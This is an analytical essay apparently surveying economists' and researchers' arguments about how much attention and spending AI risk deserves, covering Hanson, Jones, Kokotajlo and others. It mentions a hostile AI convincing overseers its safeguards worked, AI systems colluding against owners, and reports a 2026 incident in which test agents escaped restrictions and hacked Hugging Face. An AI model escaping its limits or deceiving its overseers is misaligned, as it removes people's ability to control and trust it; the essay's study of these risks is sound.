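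### Control, resilience and uncertain risks

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controlling AI by auditing systems before release, monitoring them in use and giving them access only to what a task requires. They compare this to phishing, where filtering fraudulent emails works better than trying to stop people writing them. The AI Futures Project agrees that such methods are useful while AI is roughly as capable as people, and accepts that they might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable. But it thinks developers facing a far more capable adversary would need alignment, meaning AI whose goals match what people want. Spy agencies similarly need loyal agents as well as secure computers.

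So the dispute over control is largely about how capable AI can become. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can surpass people in many practical tasks by as much as it does in chess. They predict that it will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Researchers can test these predictions with ordinary experiments, without waiting for superintelligence.

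Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning policies that improve society's ability to cope with surprises. They oppose nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because it concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They classify catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, one that research might show to be zero. Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until better measurements ruled that out. They also argue that estimates of AI's existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models.

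The AI Futures Project replies that the probability of nuclear war is also hard to estimate, yet Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider that risk speculative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. The reply seems right, because a poorly known probability should be given a wide range, and zero is a very precise estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor are more persuasive when they argue that restrictions designed for superintelligence could do lasting harm if it never came. Both sides still support transparency rules, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation, and the AI Futures Project calls its opponents "maybe 75% allies".

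Narayanan and Kapoor have since answered a critic who accepts their economics but not their views on safety. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain that these are separate arguments. Their forecast of slow change in the labour market depends on how AI spreads, while their view of misuse depends on resilience, which governments would have to pay for. Without heavy investment in resilience, governments may be forced into harsher and less effective measures. A "normal" technology can also have unpredictable effects. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, mentions AI companions and the delusions associated with flattering chatbots, which surprised most observers.

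By their own account, weak effects on jobs and output would not show that AI is safe. A later critic, oliviahelens, thinks in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but considers it the wrong thing to ask about.

### Danger that arrives before growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, argued against using growth as a yardstick in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He argues that people worried about AI risk should care about the "point of no return", when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce that risk. Some AI abilities would speed up growth and others would bring about the point of no return, each after a delay, so the two might not happen together.

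Suppose AI that can do most office work arrives this year but takes eight years to show up in GDP, because firms have to reorganise. Three years from now, a more capable system arrives that can gain political control within a year. The point of no return then comes in year four, and growth speeds up in year eight, even though the office-work AI came first.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI might become dangerous before it speeds up economic growth. Automating millions of jobs requires AI that is cheaper than workers, but a political faction might pay $1 million a day for one brilliant adviser. That comes to $365 million a year, or about 0.001 percent of American GDP. Conquering can also be quicker than building, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. A hostile system might only need to convince the people in charge that the safety measures had worked, particularly if many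 respected experts already believed so. Rival powers might also keep their best AI secret and sell little of it.

Kokotajlo finds a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output only picked up strongly around 1850. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that growth was already accelerating by 1700, when the world's population was growing by 0.18 percent a year, double an earlier rate. That is true, but a population growing at that rate takes almost four centuries to double, so nobody facing a European fleet could have used the figure as a warning. He accepts that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth would speed up there first.

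Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was not convinced, and expects the world economy to accelerate before any point of no return. In his version of a slow "takeoff", output doubles within four years (about 19 percent growth a year) before it first doubles within one year. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano argues that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier ones, so companies could deploy each generation widely before a much better one existed. The evidence on adoption so far doesn't support this for most firms, although future systems may be easier to adopt. Kokotajlo's scenarios show that danger could come before growth accelerates, but they don't show how likely that is, and he accepts that it could also come years afterward.

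### Whether economists misclassify advanced AI

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025) that training in economics leads people to misunderstand future AI. He discusses AI that could found and run companies, do research and operate unfamiliar robots after little practice. Economists sort inputs into capital and labour. They tend to picture a machine that waits for instructions if they call such AI capital, and they overlook that factories could produce it if they call it labour.

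He argues that a market for this AI could never reach equilibrium. A growing population doesn't run out of work, because people find new things to do, and a product usually gets cheaper as firms make more of it. This AI would be both a worker and a product, so building more of it would lower its cost without exhausting the useful work, and firms would never have enough of it.

In the comments on the essay, one critic replied that a market can balance supply and demand each day and still grow explosively, and that shortages of chips or electricity could raise costs. Byrnes expects designers to find substitutes for scarce parts, and thinks he and the critic differ mostly in emphasis. The critic seems right about equilibrium, and the growth models discussed earlier already include the feedback loop Byrnes describes. Byrnes's complaint applies better to economists who never consider such AI.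 An economics professor wrote in support that colleagues usually assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool.

Byrnes also thinks the world could change beyond recognition without much GDP growth, if the new technology were cheap and regulation kept the rest of the economy expensive. The same critic answers that AI able to transform many industries would raise real GDP. Both can be right. If bottlenecks remain, many tasks could become almost free while total output rose much less, and life in such an economy could still be very strange. (Statistics also miss some of what consumers gain.)

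His last argument is the most damaging to growth models as a guide to risk. Introductory economics teaches that trade leaves both sides better off than isolation. But a party that is strong enough can gain more by killing the other side and taking its property than by trading. Economists do study war and theft, but the standard growth models assume secure property and machines that serve their owners. In these models, labour's share of income can fall to zero while people who own capital live very well. The models don't address whether those people would still control their capital.

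### What growth models can add to an estimate of risk

Growth and danger can therefore come apart in both directions. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| | Little danger | Serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Adds little to GDP** | A free app that identifies birds | A secret system that helps a small group make a biological weapon or seize power |
| **Adds much to GDP** | Reliable robots and office software that people can check and switch off | Systems that run factories, power grids and armies while pursuing goals their developers misjudged |

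Economic growth and harm from AI are still related. AI that runs much of the economy has more opportunities to do harm than AI that few people use, and fast growth gives governments less time to react. But a richer society can afford better defences.

Growth models are useful for studying these links. They show which assumptions would let AI transform the economy within decades, who would receive the income, how much companies would gain by deploying a system early, and what a delay would cost. They don't estimate the probability that a system would deceive its developers or that a safeguard would fail.

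Some economists have added catastrophe to their models. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) cites a model by Charles Jones that weighs faster growth against existential risk. It also cites one by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually if its harms are uncertain. Economists can use models like these to calculate how much risk would be worth accepting for a given gain, but they have to assume how large the risk is.

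A hypothetical example shows how far evidence about growth should change an estimate of risk. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of explosive growth this century, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if it happens and 3 percent if it doesn't. The total risk is 5.1 percent. If new evidence on bottlenecks lowers the chance of explosive growth to 5 percent, the total risk falls to about 3.4 percent. Reducing the chance of explosive growth by five-sixths reduces the risk by only a third, because most of the remaining risk comes from futures with ordinary growth. To estimate that risk, researchers have to study what AI systems can do, how they behave and how well people can defend against them.

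## The case that AI risk gets too much attention

Work on AI risk uses time and money that could go to other problems, or to the same problem later. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since before 2010 that people who think about the future pay too much attention to AI risk, and too early. But he takes the possibility of rapid growth seriously. In his own model of machine labour, output eventually grows by about 40 percent a year, and he expects AI to deserve "a fair bit of effort" once it is a large part of the economy.

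### Hanson's complaint and his rule

Hanson objects to how much "altruistic mind space" AI risk takes up among the tens or hundreds of thousands of people who think about the future as a sideline. In his view, most of them can do little about AI, yet they tell everyone else that it is the priority. He made this argument in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. The number of researchers doesn't trouble him much. He thinks ten people might be enough to consider in general terms what could go wrong, and 100 probably would be.

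He would make the effort spent on each possible future "roughly proportional to probability", with "some kicker for extremity of consequences". A future with a 5 percent probability would start with 5 percent of the effort. Its share would rise to about 14 percent if its consequences were three times as serious as those of the other futures, and to half if they were 19 times as serious.

Economic theory partly supports the rule. If each doubling of the effort spent on a scenario prevents the same fraction of its harm, a fixed amount of effort is best divided in proportion to probability multiplied by harm, so the kicker should be as large as the difference in harm. Hanson wants to keep it small because nobody knows how extreme a scenario is until people have explored it, and because a scenario's importance also depends on how much leverage anyone has at each step. The second reason is better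 than the first. If a scenario has an even chance of being ordinary or 1,000 times as harmful, its expected harm is still about 500 times the ordinary level, so uncertainty about harm is a poor reason for a small kicker.

Hanson also doubts that AI is an unusually extreme risk. He argues that anything that kills everyone destroys as much as a hostile AI would, and that human values have changed so much over history that our biological descendants' values could end up as different from ours as machines' values might. This is a fair reply to people who fear that distant generations will have strange values, but it does little to answer the fear that AI will kill people alive now.

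Robin Hanson would like to see a book about the future in which AI risk takes up one chapter out of 20. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, wonders what the other 19 would be about. He thinks that either technological progress stops for good or superhuman AI becomes central to everything people do. Hanson's favourite alternative is a world run by emulations, which are software copies of human brains, but Byrnes expects the emulations to invent AI too. Whether one chapter in 20 is proportionate therefore depends on whether AI counts as one scenario or as a feature of most of them.

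Hanson's estimate of how much thought AI risk receives is his impression and isn't based on a count. His interviewer told him that many of the people AI Impacts had spoken to agreed with him, but a note in the published transcript retracts this.

### Reasons to wait

A problem that will eventually deserve a lot of effort may not deserve it yet. Hanson imagines people in the year 1000 trying to prepare for nuclear war, social media addiction and police invasions of privacy. They could have founded a field of nuclear safety, but it would have had nothing useful to study for more than 900 years. He argues that a field is worth building only if the time it takes to build roughly matches the time left before anyone needs it.

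When engineers anticipate failures that have never happened, they usually work from a detailed design. The designers of a nuclear power station can work out what would happen if any pipe or strut broke, but nobody can do that for a machine whose structure is still unknown. Other problems appear on a small scale first. Each car crash harms only a few people, so engineers could learn from crashes as they happened. Hanson expects most problems with AI to appear in the same way.

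Hanson's argument allows for some early work. His interviewer mentioned researchers who try to understand or test existing neural networks because they assume that human-level AI will come from methods much like those of 2019. Hanson did not object to their strategy if that assumption was right, but he thought those methods were unlikely to produce human-level AI within 20 years. Seven years later, the leading systems are still neural networks, so these researchers have had concrete systems to study all along.

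Byrnes lists open problems that he says researchers were already making progress on, such as how to specify an AI that limits its own side effects. He also argues that the work is urgent even without a sudden leap in AI, because research done now influences what kind of AI companies build later. Countries could agree fairly easily to drop a dangerous line of research that was decades from success, but they would struggle to stop people running finished code already on the internet.

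Hanson thinks early alarm can also do harm. He gives the example of space enthusiasts, who have announced for 50 years that the time for colonies has come, so few people will believe them when it does. In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) adds the danger of regulation, arguing that fear of nuclear disaster has kept nuclear power from most of its potential for seventy years, and that vague fears have mostly stopped other promising technologies rather than just slowed them.

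### Sudden leaps and small steps

Hanson accepts one argument for starting safety work early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, described a scenario now known as "foom", in which a small team's AI improves itself so quickly that within hours or months it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Nobody would know when this was about to start or be able to correct mistakes once it had, so all the safety work would have to be done beforehand. Hanson considers foom possible but unlikely.

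Foom is a much stronger claim than explosive growth or the intelligence explosion that Chan and colleagues describe. Either of those could happen across a whole industry, as rival companies improve their systems together. Hanson thinks ordinary testing, competition and law could keep working in that case. He is puzzled that many people who reject Yudkowsky's scenario still want a large effort on AI risk now.

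Hanson's evidence is that innovation mostly comes in small steps, or isn't very "lumpy" in his terms. In every academic field, the most-cited papers account for a fairly small part of all citations. The best locomotives have improved since about 1800 with few large jumps. AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, fitted the earlier trend once an analyst allowed for the computing power it used, though it had looked like a sudden advance. Hanson argues that even human intelligence came from modest changes to an ape's brain, which let people learn from one another and build up a culture. That example could also count against him, because those modest changes led to one species dominating the planet.

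Byrnes considers the citation data irrelevant because citations in mathematics follow the same pattern as in other fields, yet mathematics still has occasional surprises. The Poincaré conjecture, for example, went unproved for a century until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. He had built on ideas from the 1980s, but until then nobody knew whether those ideas were on the right track.

A simple calculation shows why small steps matter so much to Hanson. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average and requires successive breakthroughs that arrive at random, each taking the same time on average.

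| Breakthroughs needed | Chance that all arrive within 20 years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.08% |
| 10 | About 1 in 9 million |

But this is reassuring only if human-level AI is far away. If the ten breakthroughs together take 20 years on average instead of 200, the chance that all of them arrive within 20 years is 54 percent. Someone who gives a 90 percent probability to the longer average and 10 percent to the shorter one should put the chance at about 5 percent, almost all of it from the possibility that the shorter average is right.

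Gradual progress can also be dangerous if safety research takes longer than AI development, because people may see a problem clearly and still not solve it in time. Byrnes describes a scenario in which accidents with AI get worse each year for a decade or two. People propose many solutions, but these either fail or make the AI less useful, so developers keep experimenting with the more powerful designs.

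### What waiting earns

If human-level AI is a century away, as Hanson thought in 2019, a donor who invests money at 5 percent a year will have about 130 times as much to spend on research when it is needed. If human-level AI is five years away, the money will grow by only 28 percent.

Waiting one more year pays if:

(1 + r) · (1 + k) · (1 − h) > 1

Suppose money for research can be invested for a year at a 5 percent return. If a year of learning about AI would not make the research more effective, waiting is better than spending now as long as the chance of losing the opportunity to use the money within the year is below 4.8 percent. If that year of learning would let each dollar of research achieve 10 percent more, the limit rises to 13.4 percent.

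Hanson's example in the interview was a single breakthrough two centuries away on average, which gives an h of 0.5 percent. At that level, waiting is clearly better. Recent forecasts imply much higher values of h. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) reports a November 2026 debate between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50 percent, that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Spread evenly over the time left, those figures are about 10 percent and at least 28 percent a year. If such an explosion would end the chance to do useful safety work, a donor who agreed with Erdil should wait only if research productivity was growing by at least 6 percent a year, and one who agreed with Kokotajlo should almost certainly spend now.

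In the formula, money is the only limit, but a field also needs people. Suppose a field of 100 researchers can at most double every two years, because newcomers need training, and AI becomes dangerous in ten years. If the field starts growing now, it will have 3,200 researchers by then. If it waits five years, it will have fewer than 600 and will have done about a fifth as much work over the decade. The donor's fund would be 28 percent larger, but the extra money couldn't replace the lost years of growth.

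Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long debated AI risk with Hanson online, similarly argues that a researcher who stays away from AI risk today doesn't create an extra researcher later. Money saved now would join a larger pool in the future, when warning signs were clearer and funders more willing, and turning an extra dollar into a qualified researcher would be as hard then as it is now. Hanson replied that if nobody can move money or talent, there is nothing to discuss. But Dai accepts that both could go to a different cause today, so his argument weakens the case for saving money for later more than it weakens Hanson's complaint about priorities.

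Hanson and Dai also disagree about whether extra resources can make up for lost time. Hanson thinks solving problems depends mostly on the total resources people put in, not on how long they take. Dai thinks the safest approaches to AI depend on solving hard philosophical problems, which could take a century even if work started now. Hanson doubts that philosophy will help much, and expects rapid progress once researchers can experiment with real systems. The evidence on research productivity is against Hanson's general claim, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers raised the pace by only half, finishing 20 years of work in five would take nearly 11 times as many people.

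Hanson still wants a few people to keep checking whether it is time to work on AI risk, and he suggests a tracking system so that everyone else would know when to start.

### Competition, liability and coups

Hanson restated his case in June 2022 in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*. He starts from a future in which AI develops like earlier technologies such as energy and transport, much as Narayanan and Kapoor later did in "AI as Normal Technology". In that future, many suppliers sell systems of similar ability, and these systems improve no faster than customers can learn to use them. AI gradually takes over the roles of employees, managers and soldiers, and does harm mainly through those roles.

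Competition already limits such harm. An employer can't exploit workers too badly if the workers can find another job, and armies hold each other in check. Hanson expects AI systems to check each other in the same way, and other AI systems to advise people. If an AI stopped sending taxis where passengers were waiting, the taxi firm would soon notice and replace it.

An AI that ran a whole firm or army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. Hanson compares this to a coup, in which managers or generals stop obeying the people they are supposed to serve. Societies have long experience with coups, and he doesn't see why one led by an AI should worry outsiders more than one led by people. Where losing control could hurt bystanders, as with cars and planes, he would require the owner to carry liability insurance.

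Insurance works well for damage that an insurer can afford. No insurer could pay for a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people, and after extinction nobody would be left to make a claim. A company that expects to pay for only part of the harm it might cause has too little reason to be careful. The comparison with coups has a similar weakness, since neighbouring countries have good reason to care who controls a nuclear arsenal. Hanson's safeguards seem adequate for most accidents, but much less so for the rare disasters that people worried about AI have in mind.

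Competition might also fail as a safeguard if AI systems cooperate with each other instead of with their owners. Hanson finds it implausible that they would all merge into one system, but a smaller group could still do serious damage. Competition between companies can also push them to release systems before they are safe. Paul Christiano expects gradual progress but still considers the problem urgent.

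In 2023, after ChatGPT had alarmed many people, Hanson used his history of growth modes to estimate that the next transition would take roughly a decade. He thought that was plenty of time for standard software testing to find problems. So few past transitions may not be enough to establish that figure. Even if they are, it is about the same as the ten years in the hiring example, in which a five-year delay eliminated most of the work.

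### A century or more

In 2019, Hanson estimated that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. Researchers asked directly tended to say 40 or 50 years, but he distrusted those answers. In one survey, they put the date when most people would lose their jobs about twice as far off as the date when computers could do almost everything. He preferred to ask experienced researchers how far their own specialty had come in 20 years, because that reminded them of the obstacles they had failed to overcome.

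His estimate now looks much too long. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, reports that AI models can complete software tasks that take a professional a full day. Erdil, the more sceptical participant in the November debate, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. Around 2018, Christiano gave a 15 percent chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and a 35 percent chance within 20. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and offered to bet against them. Christiano's 20-year figure now looks close to Erdil's view.

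Some of Hanson's reasons have held up better. He pointed out that computers had long had more processing power than a cockroach's brain, yet no machine could do everything a cockroach does to survive in a messy kitchen. Robotics is still a weak point, and for 2027 Erdil expects only that AI will be able to control robots in simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Expert opinion also changes quickly enough to justify some of Hanson's distrust. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and, two months later, "alien tools" that were shaking up his profession.

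The 2026 essay *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that cautious extrapolation, once the sceptics' favourite method, now supports the other side. It cites METR's time horizon, which it says doubles every three months. At that pace, AI would go from tasks that take a day to tasks that take a working month in a little over a year. A commenter on the essay replies that extrapolating Tesla's best years would have shown the company taking over the world economy. A trend is evidence only as long as its causes last, and this applies equally to the slow trends Hanson relied on.

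Hanson would put more weight on economic data. He studied ratings of how automated about 800 kinds of American job are and found that the causes of automation hardly changed in 20 years, and that more automation had almost no effect on pay or employment. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also used economic data in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, arguing that AI companies earned about 10,000 times less than the world's knowledge workers because their models were nowhere near as capable. AI's faint effects on productivity so far are consistent with this. But if AI revenue keeps tripling each year, it would close a 10,000-fold gap in a little over eight years, so the gap doesn't support an estimate of a century. Hanson also concedes that job data track AI's ordinary effects, not its most extreme possibilities.

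Progress since 2019 has therefore been much faster than Hanson expected, but not especially sudden. Several companies have systems of similar ability, and the time horizon has risen fairly smoothly, so he may have been right that progress would come in small steps. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, its average pace since 2023, it will go from one hour to nearly eight working years in five years. Gradual progress at that speed leaves less time to build a field than Hanson assumed.

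### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. More break-ins followed. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira lists some of the investigations, including one in which METR examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

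By Hanson's own test, these incidents mean that practical work on keeping AI agents under control should start now. He wanted to see real systems go wrong in specific ways first, though even in 2019 he said people should be working on computer security and automated hacking. The Hugging Face attack also weakens his 2022 remark that no machine learning system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". The agents acted together against limits their developer had set, although breaking into a website is far from a coup. They all belonged to one company, so the attack is little evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate.

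Sceptics have pointed out that the incidents don't show that AI is likely to cause extinction. Jerry Kaplan makes that case in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), and thinks the real risks lie elsewhere. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) also separates AI safety from AI doom. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) considers anxiety about AI rational but calls the public discussion in September "absurd and irresponsible". Someone can accept all of this and still want much more work on rogue agents, since the case for that work doesn't depend on extinction being likely.

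Visible failures might even make a catastrophe less likely. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Shapira interviewed the economist Noah Smith early in 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Smith had greatly raised his estimate of the risk, but he argued that incidents with rogue AI lower it, and he expected society to respond after some "growing pains". Events that autumn partly supported his view. METR testified to the US Senate, the Federal Trade Commission investigated OpenAI and Anthropic, and AI companies promised at the White House to police themselves. However, drawing attention to the problem is easier than solving it, and break-ins have continued, as in the early part of Byrnes's story about worsening accidents. A few months is too short a time to tell whether better safeguards will work.

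Events in the same months also test Hanson's warning about false alarms. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that some of the least sensible voices dominated the discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024, that their sensational language made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 and 2026 many political decisions were driven by hopes for AI instead. Hanson predicted roughly this, though Amodei blames exaggeration rather than early warning. Byrnes had replied to Hanson in 2019 that nearly everything he read on AI safety was careful to say that nobody knew when advanced AI would come. But Hanson was worried about the 100,000 fans whose message no expert can control. Still, politicians took notice within months when agents broke into a real company, so the earlier alarms had not permanently destroyed public trust.

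## The case that AI risk gets too little attention

The complaint that AI risk gets too little attention is mostly about money, whereas Hanson's is mostly about how futurists use their time. The best-known economic version, Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), doesn't depend on explosive growth or any concern for future generations. It starts from the dollar value that American regulators already place on preventing a death.

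### The price of a 1 percent risk

Regulators call this price the value of a statistical life, and in the United States it is about $10 million. Economists infer it from how people trade money against small risks, such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

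Jones applies the same $10 million value per life to a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone. Avoiding that risk would be worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $86,000). Spread over 20 years, that amount would be $5,000 a person each year, or a little over 5 percent of GDP.

This figure is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk. It also extrapolates from evidence on much smaller risks, since a 1 percent risk is 100 times larger than those economists usually study. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk may not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk.

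Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in reduced activity to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. At that rate, a 1 percent risk would justify giving up about 13 percent of one year's GDP, roughly a ninth of the $100,000 figure. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that Americans would have paid 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid all of the pandemic's deaths.

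### How the model chooses a level of spending

In Jones's model, society divides its income y between consumption c and spending on safety x. After a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(x), or the danger passes. The best choice maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the benefit people get from consumption now, V is the value of the rest of their lives, and β discounts the future. The solution is

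s / (1 − s) = elasticity of risk × risk × value of life

where s is the share of income that goes to safety. The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, which gives about 180 for the average American. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

For the full calculation, he assumes that spending has diminishing returns:

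δ(x) = (1 − φ) · δ₀ + φ · δ₀ · e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything to reduce it, φ is the largest fraction of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Jones's baseline sets δ₀ at 1 percent and φ at a half, and assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

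| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Counting one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

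Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the initial risk between 0 and 2 percent and wide ranges for the other inputs. Optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13 percent.

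In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), he said that he can't give an exact figure but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He thinks it should be at least 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

### What the first dollar buys

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, rewrites Jones's condition in dollars in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (dated 2023 on the title page, evidently by mistake, since Jones's paper is from 2025). If a life is worth $10 million, everyone should spend another dollar as long as it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 10 million.

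Jones's baseline seems to fail this test. Spending a year's GDP costs $86,000 a person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, a reduction worth only $25,000 a person. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, buys a reduction worth about 40 cents. Optimal spending in the model is still 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, because the calculation appears to include ten years of risk reduction but only one year of costs. Including all ten years of costs has the same effect on the formula as cutting the risk tenfold, to 0.1 percent, and Jones finds that optimal spending at that level of risk is zero.

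With this correction, spending is worthwhile in the baseline only if the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the best share is still 8.3 percent of GDP. Counting one future generation raises the best share to about 5 percent of GDP even at a risk of 1 percent. So Jones's claim that a purely selfish society should spend heavily against a 1 percent risk doesn't follow from his baseline. It could still be right if safety spending is more effective than he assumes.

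Lashkari himself mostly questions whether the inputs are meaningful. People knew how Covid killed and what the costs of staying at home were, but it is less clear what "investment in AI safety" would consist of. Many proposals for reducing the risk would also slow AI development, which would mean losing some of its benefits in addition to the money spent. He compares AI with climate change, which has more predictable trends and more concrete harms, and which the United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP to prevent.

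He also asks whether a single probability is the right starting point. A government that distrusts every estimate might plan for the highest one it finds plausible, which could justify more spending than the average estimate would.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. They argue that governments should spend far more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think a democracy shouldn't rely on that argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk.

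They consider disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, and start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade. That gives an American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a disaster in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

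They propose a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume that it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation is:

- Lowering the risk by 0.1 points saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
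- Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, well above the cost.

About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that figure and less cautious values for the other inputs, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

However, about $300 billion of the package's itemised cost is for preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The total could therefore pass the test even if the AI part achieved nothing. On the cautious assumptions, the AI part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but $10 billion over ten years is also only $1 billion a year, about 1/300 of Jones's 1 percent of GDP.

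The two calculations also differ in how much they assume spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, the first $400 billion would lower it by about 0.005 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points in Shulman and Thornley's cautious case. If their figure is right, the first dollar spent in Jones's model would yield about $8 of benefit instead of 40 cents. They defend 0.1 points as plausible but don't derive it from evidence about particular programmes.

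### How much risk faster growth is worth

So far the question has been how much to spend if AI arrives anyway. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks whether a society should use dangerous AI in the first place if the reward is growth of 10 percent a year. In his simplest model, people should keep using it as long as

yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life < growth rate

He values a year of an average American's life at about six times annual consumption. A yearly risk of 2 percent is therefore an expected loss worth 12 percent of annual consumption, which is more than the 10 percent growth, so society should stop at once. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the expected loss is only 6 percent and society should continue. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so even then society should eventually stop.

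The stopping point depends on γ, the measure from the interest-rate test of how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, society should continue for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times as rich and the accumulated risk of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. Jones calls the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up", so these results illustrate how the trade-off works and are not estimates of how dangerous AI is.

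A second version calculates the largest one-time chance of extinction that a society should accept in exchange for AI's benefits, which avoids having to guess the actual risk.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

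With γ at 2 or more, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives change the result because that limit doesn't apply to them. In the table, "longer lives" means that AI cuts the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer may reasonably accept some risk of dying from AI.

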